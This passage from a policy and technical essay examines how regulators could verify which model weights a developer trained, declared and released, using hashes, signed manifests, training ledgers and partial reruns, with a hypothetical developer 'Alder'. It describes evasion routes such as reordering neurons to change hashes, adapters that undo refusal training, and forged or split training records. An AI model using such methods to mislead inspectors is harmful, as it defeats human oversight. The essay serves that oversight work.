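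So far, the known adopters mainly distribute weights for download. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has published every model in its NGC Catalog with an OMS signature since March 2025, and it signs each model version. IBM calls its own signatures an experimental feature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's model hub Kaggle as an adopter but describes a prototype, which automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity. Such a signature shows who uploaded the files, but not necessarily who trained the model. Customers of a closed model such as Finch have no files to check against a signature.

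### How long hashing takes

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies 2 TB. Reading and hashing it at 2 GB a second takes about 17 minutes.

Measured speeds vary widely. In one benchmark, an early version of Sigstore's software signed a 14 GB model in 12.2 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors, and in 2.1 seconds when it hashed 1 GB shards in parallel. At the faster rate, 2 TB would take about five minutes. On a machine with two virtual processors and little memory, the same model took about two minutes by either method, and at that rate 2 TB would take around five hours. These figures come from a single run, so they are only a rough guide.

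Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, consider hashing on ordinary processors a bottleneck because it can take several minutes for a 100 GB model, and they expect an operator to check dozens of model variants a day. Gan and Ghodsi want to check a model every time a machine loads it, and by hashing on the GPU they made this up to 269 times faster than their baseline. For a filing, Alder has to hash each release only once, after a training run of weeks or months, so even a five-hour wait would not justify leaving the hash out.

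### What a match proves

If an inspector hashes the files on one of Alder's servers and gets the filed value, she knows that they are the same, bit for bit, as the files Alder hashed for the filing. She can rely on the match because nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The match doesn't confirm the compute figure, the training data or the service itself, and the signature shows only that somebody with Alder's credentials vouched for the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can include further claims in the signed record, such as a test score or the steps that produced the model, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. But if the compute figure turned out to be false, Alder could no longer claim that the figure referred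 to different weights.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so the inspector can't tell from two hashes whether the models are nearly identical or unrelated. Many harmless changes also produce a mismatch, while some of the most important changes to a service leave the weight files alone:

| Change | Hash of the base weight files | Behaviour |
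|---|---|---|
| Dividing the same weights among more or fewer files | Changes | Same |
| Editing the descriptive text in a file's header | Changes | Same |
| Putting the neurons of a layer in a different order | Changes | Same, apart from rounding |
| Storing 16-bit weights at 32 bits | Changes | Same or nearly the same |
| Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits | Changes | Usually slightly different |
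| Loading an adapter beside the weights | Same | Can change greatly |
| Replacing the tokenizer or chat template | Same | Can change greatly |
| Rewriting the system prompt | Same | Can change greatly |
| Changing the filters | Same | Different requests and answers get through |
| Routing some requests to another variant | Same for each variant | Depends on which variant answers |

The reordering of neurons shows how many different files can describe one model. In a simple network, two neighbouring layers compute W₂σ(W₁x). Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a function that the network applies to each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the neurons. Because σ treats every neuron alike, shuffling before or after it gives the same result, and Pᵀ undoes the shuffle:

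W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

A developer could change a model's weight hash without users noticing by reordering the neurons in a hidden layer. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices into and out of that layer, and P is a permutation matrix, the developer would replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,000 × 9,999 × … × 1 possible orders, and practically every one gives a hash different from the original.

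Hashing the tables of weights themselves, in a fixed order, would remove some false alarms. Gan and Ghodsi can compute a hash for each layer in the GPU's memory, which should not depend on how the developer divided the weights into files. These hashes still change if the developer reorders neurons or uses a new number format. In those cases Alder can file the old and new hashes, along with the program that converts one version into the other. If the conversion always gives the same result, an inspector can test Alder's claim that it only changed the format by running the program on the old weights and checking that the output has the new hash.

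An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original files, so their hash stays the same. The common LoRA method replaces a table of weights W with W + BA in the computation, where B and A are long, narrow tables. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 262,144, or 0.4 per cent as many. That can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse certain requests. Spoczynski and Melara therefore want a separate measurement for the adapter and a cryptographic link between it and the base model.

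### What the manifest has to list

The weight files and a description of their format are nearly enough for a declaration about training. A manifest that also serves a safety test would contain:

- every weight file and adapter, with its hash, its number format and the base model to which an adapter belongs;
- the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends;
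- the system prompt, the filters with their own weights and thresholds, and the rules that decide which variant receives a request;
- the version of the serving software and the settings for choosing the next word;
- the hash function, the shard size and a list of the files left out;
- for a converted or further trained model, the hash of its predecessor and a description of the change.

The list of omitted files needs attention. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing software records which files it ignored when signing and can automatically ignore them again during verification. That makes sense for Git's internal files, but if Alder left out the chat template, it could later replace the template without invalidating the signature.

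Alder also needs at least two hashes, one for the weights and one for the whole served configuration. It may rewrite the system prompt every week, and if it filed only a combined hash, each rewrite would seem to break the link to the compute declaration. A Merkle tree can hold both hashes, with the weights on one branch and the rest of the configuration on another. The compute declaration would cite the hash of the weights branch, and the safety report would cite the root hash. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, each claim would have its own S.

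A manifest describes routing rules but doesn't show which rule applied to a particular user on a particular day. Somebody has to examine the running service to find that out.

### Secret weights

The hash is useful even if the official at the AI Office never sees Finch's weights to compare it with, because it is also a commitment. Once Alder has filed it, Alder can't find different weights that match it. The official learns practically nothing about the weights from the hash, since nobody can guess 200 GB of numbers.

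A hash can give away a short text such as a system prompt, because a competitor who suspects what it says could hash the suspected wording and compare. Alder should therefore add a long random number to each short item before hashing it, and keep the number for a later check. The full manifest can also reveal details such as the model's size, so Alder may prefer to publish only the root and give the rest to the regulator.

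Suppose Alder files the hash of Finch 2 in June and replaces the model in December. The following spring, the official investigates an incident from the autumn and wants to test the weights from that time. Alder brings the stored files to an inspection on its own premises, or to a secure environment from which nobody can copy them. The official hashes them on a machine she controls, because a machine under Alder's control could display the filed hash whatever the files contained. If the hashes match, she has the weights that Alder declared. Without the June hash, she would have no way to tell if Alder had handed over a better-behaved checkpoint instead.

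If Alder lodged the root of a Merkle tree built over small blocks, the official could check whether Alder still has the weights before she needs them. Finch's 200 GB would divide into 200,000 blocks of 1 MB. She would pick 300 at random, or 0.15 per cent of the weights, and Alder would show her those blocks along with the 18 or so hashes that connect each one to the lodged root. If Alder had lost 1 per cent of the blocks, the chance that it still had all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A plain hash of a 20 GB file wouldn't work for this, because it can be checked only against the whole file.

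The official would still need proof that Alder's servers had loaded the declared weights.

### The duty to keep the weights

The commitment is of little use if Alder can delete the weights and simply report that they are gone. The EU code's ten-year rule applies to documentation, and no one can test a model using only a description of it.

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare, but not inspections. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus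 3*.

The promise is still useful to a regulator, but it has gaps. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that it lasts only as long as the company does and suggests that somebody else should take over the weights if the company ceases to exist. The wording also leaves unclear whether "model" means every version and number format that customers used. It doesn't mention the tokenizer, system prompt or filters, which are needed to rebuild the service, and it includes no commitment to publish hashes or admit inspectors.

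A legal duty would close these gaps, and storage would cost little. Two terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive, and Anthropic calls preservation a small and low-cost step. Security is a more serious concern, because every stored copy is another that somebody could steal. Encrypting the copy and keeping it offline would reduce that risk. The duty should begin when Alder files the hash and should bind any company that takes over the model.

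### Model registries

A public register of models would be an obvious place for the hash. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries in which developers would have to enter powerful models before the public gets access to them. In its example, a model qualifies if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP or 10¹⁴ tokens to train, or if it uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time. Models connected to fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks would qualify at 10²³ FLOP.

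The developer would report the model's size, training compute, data, architecture and hardware, along with security measures and test results, and review the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues ask for the model family's name, a unique name for each version, its market status and its date of deployment to identify the model, but their list of basic information doesn't include a hash.

They also want to spare developers a full entry for every small update. A new version would need one if it exceeded the most capable earlier version by about 20 per cent in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability, or if it came out long after the first registration. Otherwise the developer would only have to register its name. Finch 2 took 18 per cent more compute than Finch 1. If both were twenty times larger, and so large enough to qualify, Alder could register version 2 with only a new name,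 unless one of its other measurements had risen more steeply. The rule reduces paperwork, but it provides the weakest identification for small updates, which are the hardest to tell apart from outside.

The lack of a hash also weakens the enforcement that McKernon and colleagues propose, in which companies that use a powerful model verify that it is on the register. Birch, which licenses the weights, could find "Finch 2" on the register but couldn't confirm that it had received the registered files. A hash would let Birch check this. It would also fit the proposal's principle of requiring as little as possible, since it is 64 characters long and contains no trade secrets.

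Among the filing rules, only the EU form has a place for a weight hash, in its optional "model authenticity" field. Cybersecurity agencies have gone further, but only in voluntary guidance.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Its main purpose is to help users quickly find out whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects them. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2026) lists each component's hash and the name of the hash function among the elements added since the 2021 edition.

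Two months earlier, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had published minimum elements for AI systems. The elements for each model include a name, an identifier, a version, a date, a producer, a hash and the hash function. They also include a hash for each dataset and a description of the model's ancestry, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. This list is closer to the manifest Alder needs than any of the legal forms.

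The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's example of a model hash is "the hash of the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so two honest authors could choose different files and enter different values for the same model. The group lists filters as descriptions under security controls and the tokenizer as a property of the input, so neither has its own hash field. It lists no element for the system prompt.

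SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for bills of materials, can record a weight hash because both have fields for a component's hash. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions SPDX, an international standard, as an alternative format for a signed model manifest, but considers it more elaborate than signing requires. *Minimum Elements*, which proposes a tool for checking bills of materials, records the models in an AI system using CycloneDX's component type for machine-learning models.

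Access to the files is a bigger problem. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that anyone completing a bill of materials without the model's files should enter the hash as "unknown". A company that builds recruitment software on Finch's API doesn't have those files, so it could complete its bill of materials correctly and still have no record of which weights rank applicants.

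## Linking compute and data declarations to a checkpoint

Suppose an inspector has found files on Alder's servers that match the filed hash of Finch 2. The match doesn't show whether Alder used 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make them, so she needs a record of how Alder made the weights. She also has to know what the figure should include, which isn't obvious.

### Which operations count

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines starts from a general rule. The provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex then applies the rule to particular kinds of work:

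| Work | Counts when testing for systemic risk? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can't access, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer later merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
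| Training the parent model in a distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Generating private synthetic data can add a lot to the declared compute. If Alder generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The same rule presumably applies to reinforcement learning, where the model generates many answers and is trained on their scores. If so, Alder's 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP include the compute for generating the answers but not for training the reward model.

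The table applies when a provider works out whether its model carries systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights, so one set of weights can have two correct compute totals.

Providers can choose how to estimate the total, and the annex describes two methods. For many large language models, the compute is roughly

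C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Finch 1 has 100 billion parameters and Alder trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, the peak speed and the average utilisation, meaning the share of the peak that the chips actually reach. With 4,000 chips, a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent, Alder would need about 65 days to get to the same total.

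The estimate only has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported value. For a reported 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this allows anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The difference between versions 1 and 2 is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well within that margin, so an inspector can't identify the version from the figure even when the provider has reported it honestly and correctly.

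### The ledger for Finch

The problem grows when a developer makes more than two versions. Suppose Alder also trains Finch 1 on program code for another 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases the result as Finch Code. It then averages the weights of Finch Code and Finch 2 to make Finch 3. Finally, it trains Finch Mini, a model with 8 billion parameters, from random weights on 2 trillion tokens that Finch 2 has written. Here is the count for each release:

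| Checkpoint | Starting weights | Compute added (FLOP) | Cumulative total (FLOP) | To two significant figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch 1 | Random | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Finch 2 | Finch 1 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Finch Code | Finch 1 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Finch 3 | Finch 2 and Finch Code | Almost none | 1.13 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Finch Mini | Random | 9.0 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²³ |

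Only Finch 2 and Finch 3 exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and after rounding they have the same total, although their weights differ.

For Finch 3, the annex requires Alder to include the compute that trained the merged weights. It doesn't cover the case where both parents come from the same pre-training run. Adding the parents' totals gives 2.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that counts the 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training twice. Alder ran the pre-training once, so it seems right to count it once, as the table does.

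The annex doesn't say which compute total to compare with the threshold when branches never merge. If Alder had made only two branches of 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total including shared pre-training would have been 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each checkpoint and 1.04 × 10²⁵ for the whole family. The Commission treats the family as one model, but the general rule favours the lower total, since training one branch adds nothing to the capabilities of the other.

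Distillation can make the compute total misleadingly small. Updating Mini's weights takes 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion, or 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. If Alder discards half of what Finch 2 generates, Finch 2 has to generate 4 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so this adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP that trained Finch 2 don't count. If Alder publishes the synthetic text, the compute used to generate it doesn't count either, and Mini's total falls by almost 90 per cent without any change to its weights. The Commission excludes this compute because nobody may be able to tell published synthetic text from other public data. That is a reasonable exemption for a company that finds the text online, but an odd one for the company that generated it.

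A filing with one total for "Finch" can't show any of this. It would need a line for each released checkpoint, giving its weight hash, its predecessors and the compute used to train it further from them.

### Recording a training run

Alder can produce such a ledger from the records it keeps during training, if it keeps them in a form that it can't quietly rewrite. One way is to make each entry depend on the one before:

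eᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁ ‖ r ‖ cᵢ ‖ dᵢ ‖ pᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

H is the hash function again, and ‖ joins values end to end. Entry i contains the previous entry, an identifier r for the run, the hash cᵢ of the latest checkpoint, the hash dᵢ of a list of the data used since the previous checkpoint, the hash pᵢ of the code and settings, and the hash aᵢ of the chips' activity logs. If Alder later changes the data list behind entry 300, that entry and all later ones change. The chain for Finch 2 would begin with the last entry for Finch 1, and the entry for Finch 3 would have two predecessors.

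Alder could still recompute the whole chain with invented contents, so it should deposit the latest entry with someone else at regular intervals during training, say once a week.

Even a chain filed on time shows only that certain files existed on certain dates. Chips sometimes compute a wrong value without reporting an error, and the damage can spread into later checkpoints. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that reruns selected layers of a language model during pre-training to find such faults, and lets training resume only from checkpoints that a successful rerun supports. A checksum alone is not enough to catch them, because it confirms only that the stored bytes match what the software saved, which may already have been wrong. For the same reason, a checksum alone can't show an inspector whether a developer saved made-up checkpoints.

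The activity logs would be more convincing if they came from the chips instead of from Alder's own software. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips' firmware pause at random moments and hash the part of the model's weights then in memory. An inspector later reads these hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer has to produce matching weights and a record of the training that led to them, which it could not do for a run it was keeping hidden.

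Shavit calculates how many chips the inspectors would have to sample, assuming that each chip saves a hash every ten days on average and that the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. With a threshold of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an owner of 100,000 chips, they would need 771 samples a year. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, so Finch 2 would be too small. Covering a run of that size would take roughly twice as many samples. The number of samples looks manageable, but the scheme also depends on new firmware, a register of who owns which chip, and inspectors who can detect physical tampering.

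### Rerunning segments of the run

To check that one checkpoint really leads to the next, somebody can repeat the training between them. Shavit builds on earlier work called proof-of-learning, as do Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer commits to a training transcript, which consists of the data in the order of use, the code and settings with their random seeds, and the checkpoints.
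2. The verifier picks some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. For each segment, she loads the first checkpoint and trains it on the declared data.
4. She compares her result with the developer's second checkpoint.

The two results almost never agree exactly, so the verifier needs a measure of distance. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the two results by the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

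error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the developer's checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between two lists of weights. If the weights moved by 10 units and the rerun ends 0.2 units from the filed checkpoint, the error is about 0.02. The verifier sets the tolerance by rerunning the same segment several times and seeing how much the results vary.

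She doesn't have to rerun much of the training. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, then k random draws hit at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For s = 5 per cent, 59 draws give a 95 per cent chance of detection, however many segments there are. If Alder saved 1,000 checkpoints of Finch 1, testing 59 segments would take about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Alder's 4,000 chips could do that in almost four days, but a regulator with 100 chips would need about five months. With 10,000 checkpoints, the same test would need a tenth of the compute but more storage. A checkpoint that can restart training also contains the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. For Finch, each such checkpoint might take 1.4 TB, so 10,000 would take 14,000 TB.

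Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, reduce the storage by having the developer commit to all the checkpoints from each epoch (one full pass through the data) with a single Merkle root. After the commitment, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will check, and the developer can delete the others. This cut the storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A large language model is often trained on most of its data only once, so Alder would have to choose an interval shorter than an epoch, such as a day.

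They also tried to do without the reruns by using a statistical model to compare the submitted training record with the verifier's own training run. It detected heavy tampering with the updates but missed invented runs that reused genuine statistics, which only the reruns caught. In 2,700 runs on three types of network, the combined method wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of the honest ones. The networks had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so Finch is at least 200,000 times as large. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mostly because of the verifier's own run. Nobody would pay for that for Finch, so the reruns are the part worth keeping.

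Researchers have shown that developers could forge the records that earlier proof-of-learning schemes relied on, so newer proposals restrict what counts as a valid run. Shavit points out that a developer could understate a model's compute by reporting one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the final weights of the one before. Alder could then present Finch 2 as a model that took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To prevent this, the developer has to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random number generator, so that the verifier can regenerate them. A run that starts from an older model has to cite that model's last entry.

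### Why two honest runs differ

The differences between honest reruns come mostly from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders produces results that still differ in the last bit after rounding to 16 bits. Different types of GPU divide the work differently, so they add in different orders. Over thousands of training steps, these differences grow until the weights clearly diverge, even with the same data, seed and software.

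So the verifier needs a tolerance, and a cheater can try to stay within it. The verifier also needs the checkpoints themselves, because comparing hashes can't show whether two sets of weights are close.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences instead of tolerating them. The developer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each intermediate step, which usually makes their results match. Occasionally a value lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one machine rounds up and the other rounds down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

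When training can be repeated to produce identical weights, a developer and an auditor can settle a dispute by comparing hashes. The method is called optimistic because everyone accepts the developer's result unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the training, builds a Merkle tree of her own checkpoints and compares its root with the developer's. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then reruns only the disputed segment. A developer who refuses to reveal a value fails the audit.

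This method is attractive to Finch in theory, but using it would be expensive. Large developers train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and moving to 64 bits would make training much slower. An auditor would also have to repeat the whole training run. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the rerun, but they are even further from practical use. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove the training of a small image model on a single batch of 16 inputs.

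### Which data the run used

A hash of a dataset list identifies the list Alder declared, but it doesn't show that Alder trained on exactly that data. Alder could have used only half of it, or all of it plus an undeclared collection. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data, and raises the concern that a developer might train on its own scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. The trust would therefore ask for checkpoints with the indices of the data used for each, and rerun the training steps itself or through a third party bound to secrecy.

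Choi and colleagues tie the list to the run more tightly. They compute the random seed of the run from the hashes of all the data points, d₁ to dₐ:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ x)

Here x is a short random number that the developer chooses, so that it can try several seeds. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If Alder later changed one document in the list, the seed would change, and the new seed would give a completely different data order from the one used to train the checkpoints.

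The order of the training data leaves traces because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's prediction error on a given text from its average error on texts held back from training. On average, the difference is largest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the text, and then fades. A verifier who computes this difference for 1 per cent of the data can test whether each checkpoint follows from its declared segment, without any retraining. Together with checking the seed, this takes about 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original training. For Finch 1 that would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a month on 100 chips.

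Most of their experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. They then falsified the transcripts in various ways:

- When a transcript switched from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped abruptly, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier segments.
- When they left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data, the memory test consistently distinguished the falsified segments from honest ones, even at 5 per cent.
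- When they added undeclared data to one segment, the memory test noticed nothing, because the verifier can't test texts she doesn't know about. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning it exposed the addition. This worked with 50 per cent more data of the same kind and with 5 per cent more of a different kind, program code.

The memory effect also appeared in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and was clearer in the larger ones. Choi and colleagues present their work as an opening proposal without formal guarantees. The method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, as well as small-scale copyright violations. It can therefore support a declaration about the bulk of the data, but not a declaration that a particular book is absent.

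It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data as it trains, so nobody can fix the order in advance. The inspector could check Finch's 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training fairly well, but the reinforcement learning that took Finch over the threshold would be the hardest stage to verify. Alder could log the generated answers with their scores, and a verifier could rerun the updates from the log, but she would have less protection against a log that Alder had designed to produce the right checkpoint.

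### What is feasible for a model like Finch

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine these methods for the hardest case, in which states verify each other's large training runs. They think partial reruns could become one of several workable layers of verification, and they outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found. But they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

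The verifier also needs to check the code, because a program presented as training code could do something else, such as copy finished weights out of the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers submit code with a fixed structure, where one function computes the direction of each update and another, very short one applies it. The verifier can then replace the first function with her own version and see whether the results agree.

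Secrecy is another obstacle, since a transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides have checked and that have no outside connection. The developer files only hashes beforehand, then brings the data and checkpoints to the cluster for the rerun.

Such a cluster doesn't have to be large. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints much more often, and the verifier could then choose from the resulting shorter segments. If Alder divided one of its 1,000 segments into another 1,000, each piece would take about six chip-hours, spread over however many chips are needed to hold the model. This seems the most realistic option for the AI Office, provided that Alder submits the hashes of the new checkpoints before the verifier chooses again.

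Reruns confirm the training Alder declared, but they can't reveal training it left out. For that, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the chips' total use. At 40 per cent utilisation, Finch's pre-training would take 6.25 million chip-hours. If Alder's machines were busy for 7.36 million, the remaining 1.11 million would be enough for the reinforcement learning that led to version 2. But if utilisation was really 34 per cent, pre-training alone would take all 7.36 million. Utilisation varies from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and the hardware, and power or temperature sensors narrow the range only partly. Baker and colleagues accept that the method suits cases where a fairly small undeclared share doesn't matter. The 18 per cent difference between Finch 1 and Finch 2 could easily fall within the margin of error.

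They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, though less certain to work. Many people know roughly how a company trained its model. Meta's published credits for Llama 3, for example, list 529 contributors. An engineer who had worked on the reinforcement learning could tell the AI Office that the filing omitted it, an omission that rerunning the declared segments would not reveal.

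### Testing descent from the weights alone

When no training record exists, an outsider who has two sets of weights can still test whether they are related. Every model starts from random numbers, and many traces of them survive training. One is the order of the neurons in a layer, which is arbitrary and so should not match between models that started independently. If neuron 4,512 does much the same job in both models, and the same is true of thousands of other neurons, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

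*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test measures the similarity of two models, then repeatedly shuffles the neurons of one and measures again. If the models are independent, the original order is equivalent to a random shuffle, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 999 shuffled copies. The user can therefore set the rate of false alarms in advance, as long as the assumptions about training hold. Among the 210 pairs of 21 open models, the test identified every related pair. A developer could defeat it by reordering the neurons, so the paper also offers a second version that first matches neurons by their activity. This version has no exact error rate, though it behaved in the experiments as if it had one.

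With such a test, the AI Office could detect a model that a company declares as new but has built on somebody else's weights. The test would link Finch 2, Finch Code and Finch 3 to Finch 1. It would miss Finch Mini, which learned from Finch 2 but started from its own random weights. It also gives no compute figure, and in its basic form it doesn't show which of two related models came first.

A dispute over Huawei's model Pangu Pro MoE shows how much the evidence of a model's origin depends on the choice of test. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. The group measured how widely the weights spread in each layer's attention component, the part that relates words to one another. It then compared the pattern across layers in the two models and reported a correlation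 of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained its own innovations, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Defenders of Huawei also objected that the same measure gives high values for models with no known connection.

The objection is serious. A correlation of 0.927 isn't an error rate, and networks of similar design may well develop similar patterns from the first layer to the last, so the figure means little without a large set of unrelated models for comparison. The test is also too weak to clear Huawei. Whether Huawei started from existing weights would affect the declared total under the European Commission's counting rules, because a model that does so has to include the compute that trained those weights. If Huawei had lodged a record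 at the start of training, an outside laboratory could have regenerated the random starting weights and rerun the first few segments.

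## When the tested checkpoint is not the released one

A training ledger can show how Alder made Finch 2, but a safety test covers only the checkpoint the testers had. If Alder then releases a different checkpoint, the published result applies to weights that no customer uses. This can be deliberate, but more often it results from timing.

Suppose Alder's reinforcement learning runs from 4 March to 12 June at a steady 1.6 × 10²² FLOP a day, and Alder wants to release Finch 2 the day it ends. An outside laboratory needs three weeks to test the model and write its report, so it has to start on 22 May with that day's checkpoint. The remaining training adds about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is only 3 per cent of Finch's total, well within the 30 per cent tolerance for a filed compute figure, but it is a fifth of the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns much of what it should and shouldn't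 answer. Alder may also be training several candidates in parallel, and the one it picks in June may not descend from the tested checkpoint. Under the EU's broad definition, all the candidates are one model, so the notification doesn't distinguish them.

Real evaluations take about as long. The research organisation METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to get past that model's safeguards. If evaluations had to start again for every new checkpoint, a developer could release only weights that it had stopped improving weeks earlier.

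### How system cards describe the tested snapshot

Anthropic tests several snapshots, its word for checkpoints, during training. It uses the release candidate's results and the trend leading up to them to decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold. The evaluations in the Opus 5 card cover the final snapshot with its safeguards unless Anthropic specifies otherwise.

This is a sensible default, because readers only have to look for exceptions. For Opus 5, the exceptions include some of the most important outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, received early checkpoints for its simulated cyberattacks. Contractors and Anthropic itself also used an earlier snapshot when they tried to break the safeguards. Even a test of the final weights can use a configuration that no customer gets. The standard harmful-request tests ran without the real-time probes that Anthropic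 uses in production, and the tests of its consumer app used a "near-final" system prompt.

An outsider can't match these descriptions to the release. Anthropic explains what a snapshot is but doesn't give a date, number or hash for the final one, so only people inside the company can tell which weights "final snapshot" refers to. The official could reasonably assume that the pinned identifier for Opus 5 points to that snapshot, but she would have to trust Anthropic on this.

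In Anthropic's EU filing for Opus 5, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the field for the versioned model name contains "Claude Opus 5" and a link to Anthropic's page of system cards. The product name connects the filing to the Opus 5 system card, but neither the name nor the link identifies the exact weights that either document describes. A hash of the final snapshot's weights, printed in both documents, would identify them.

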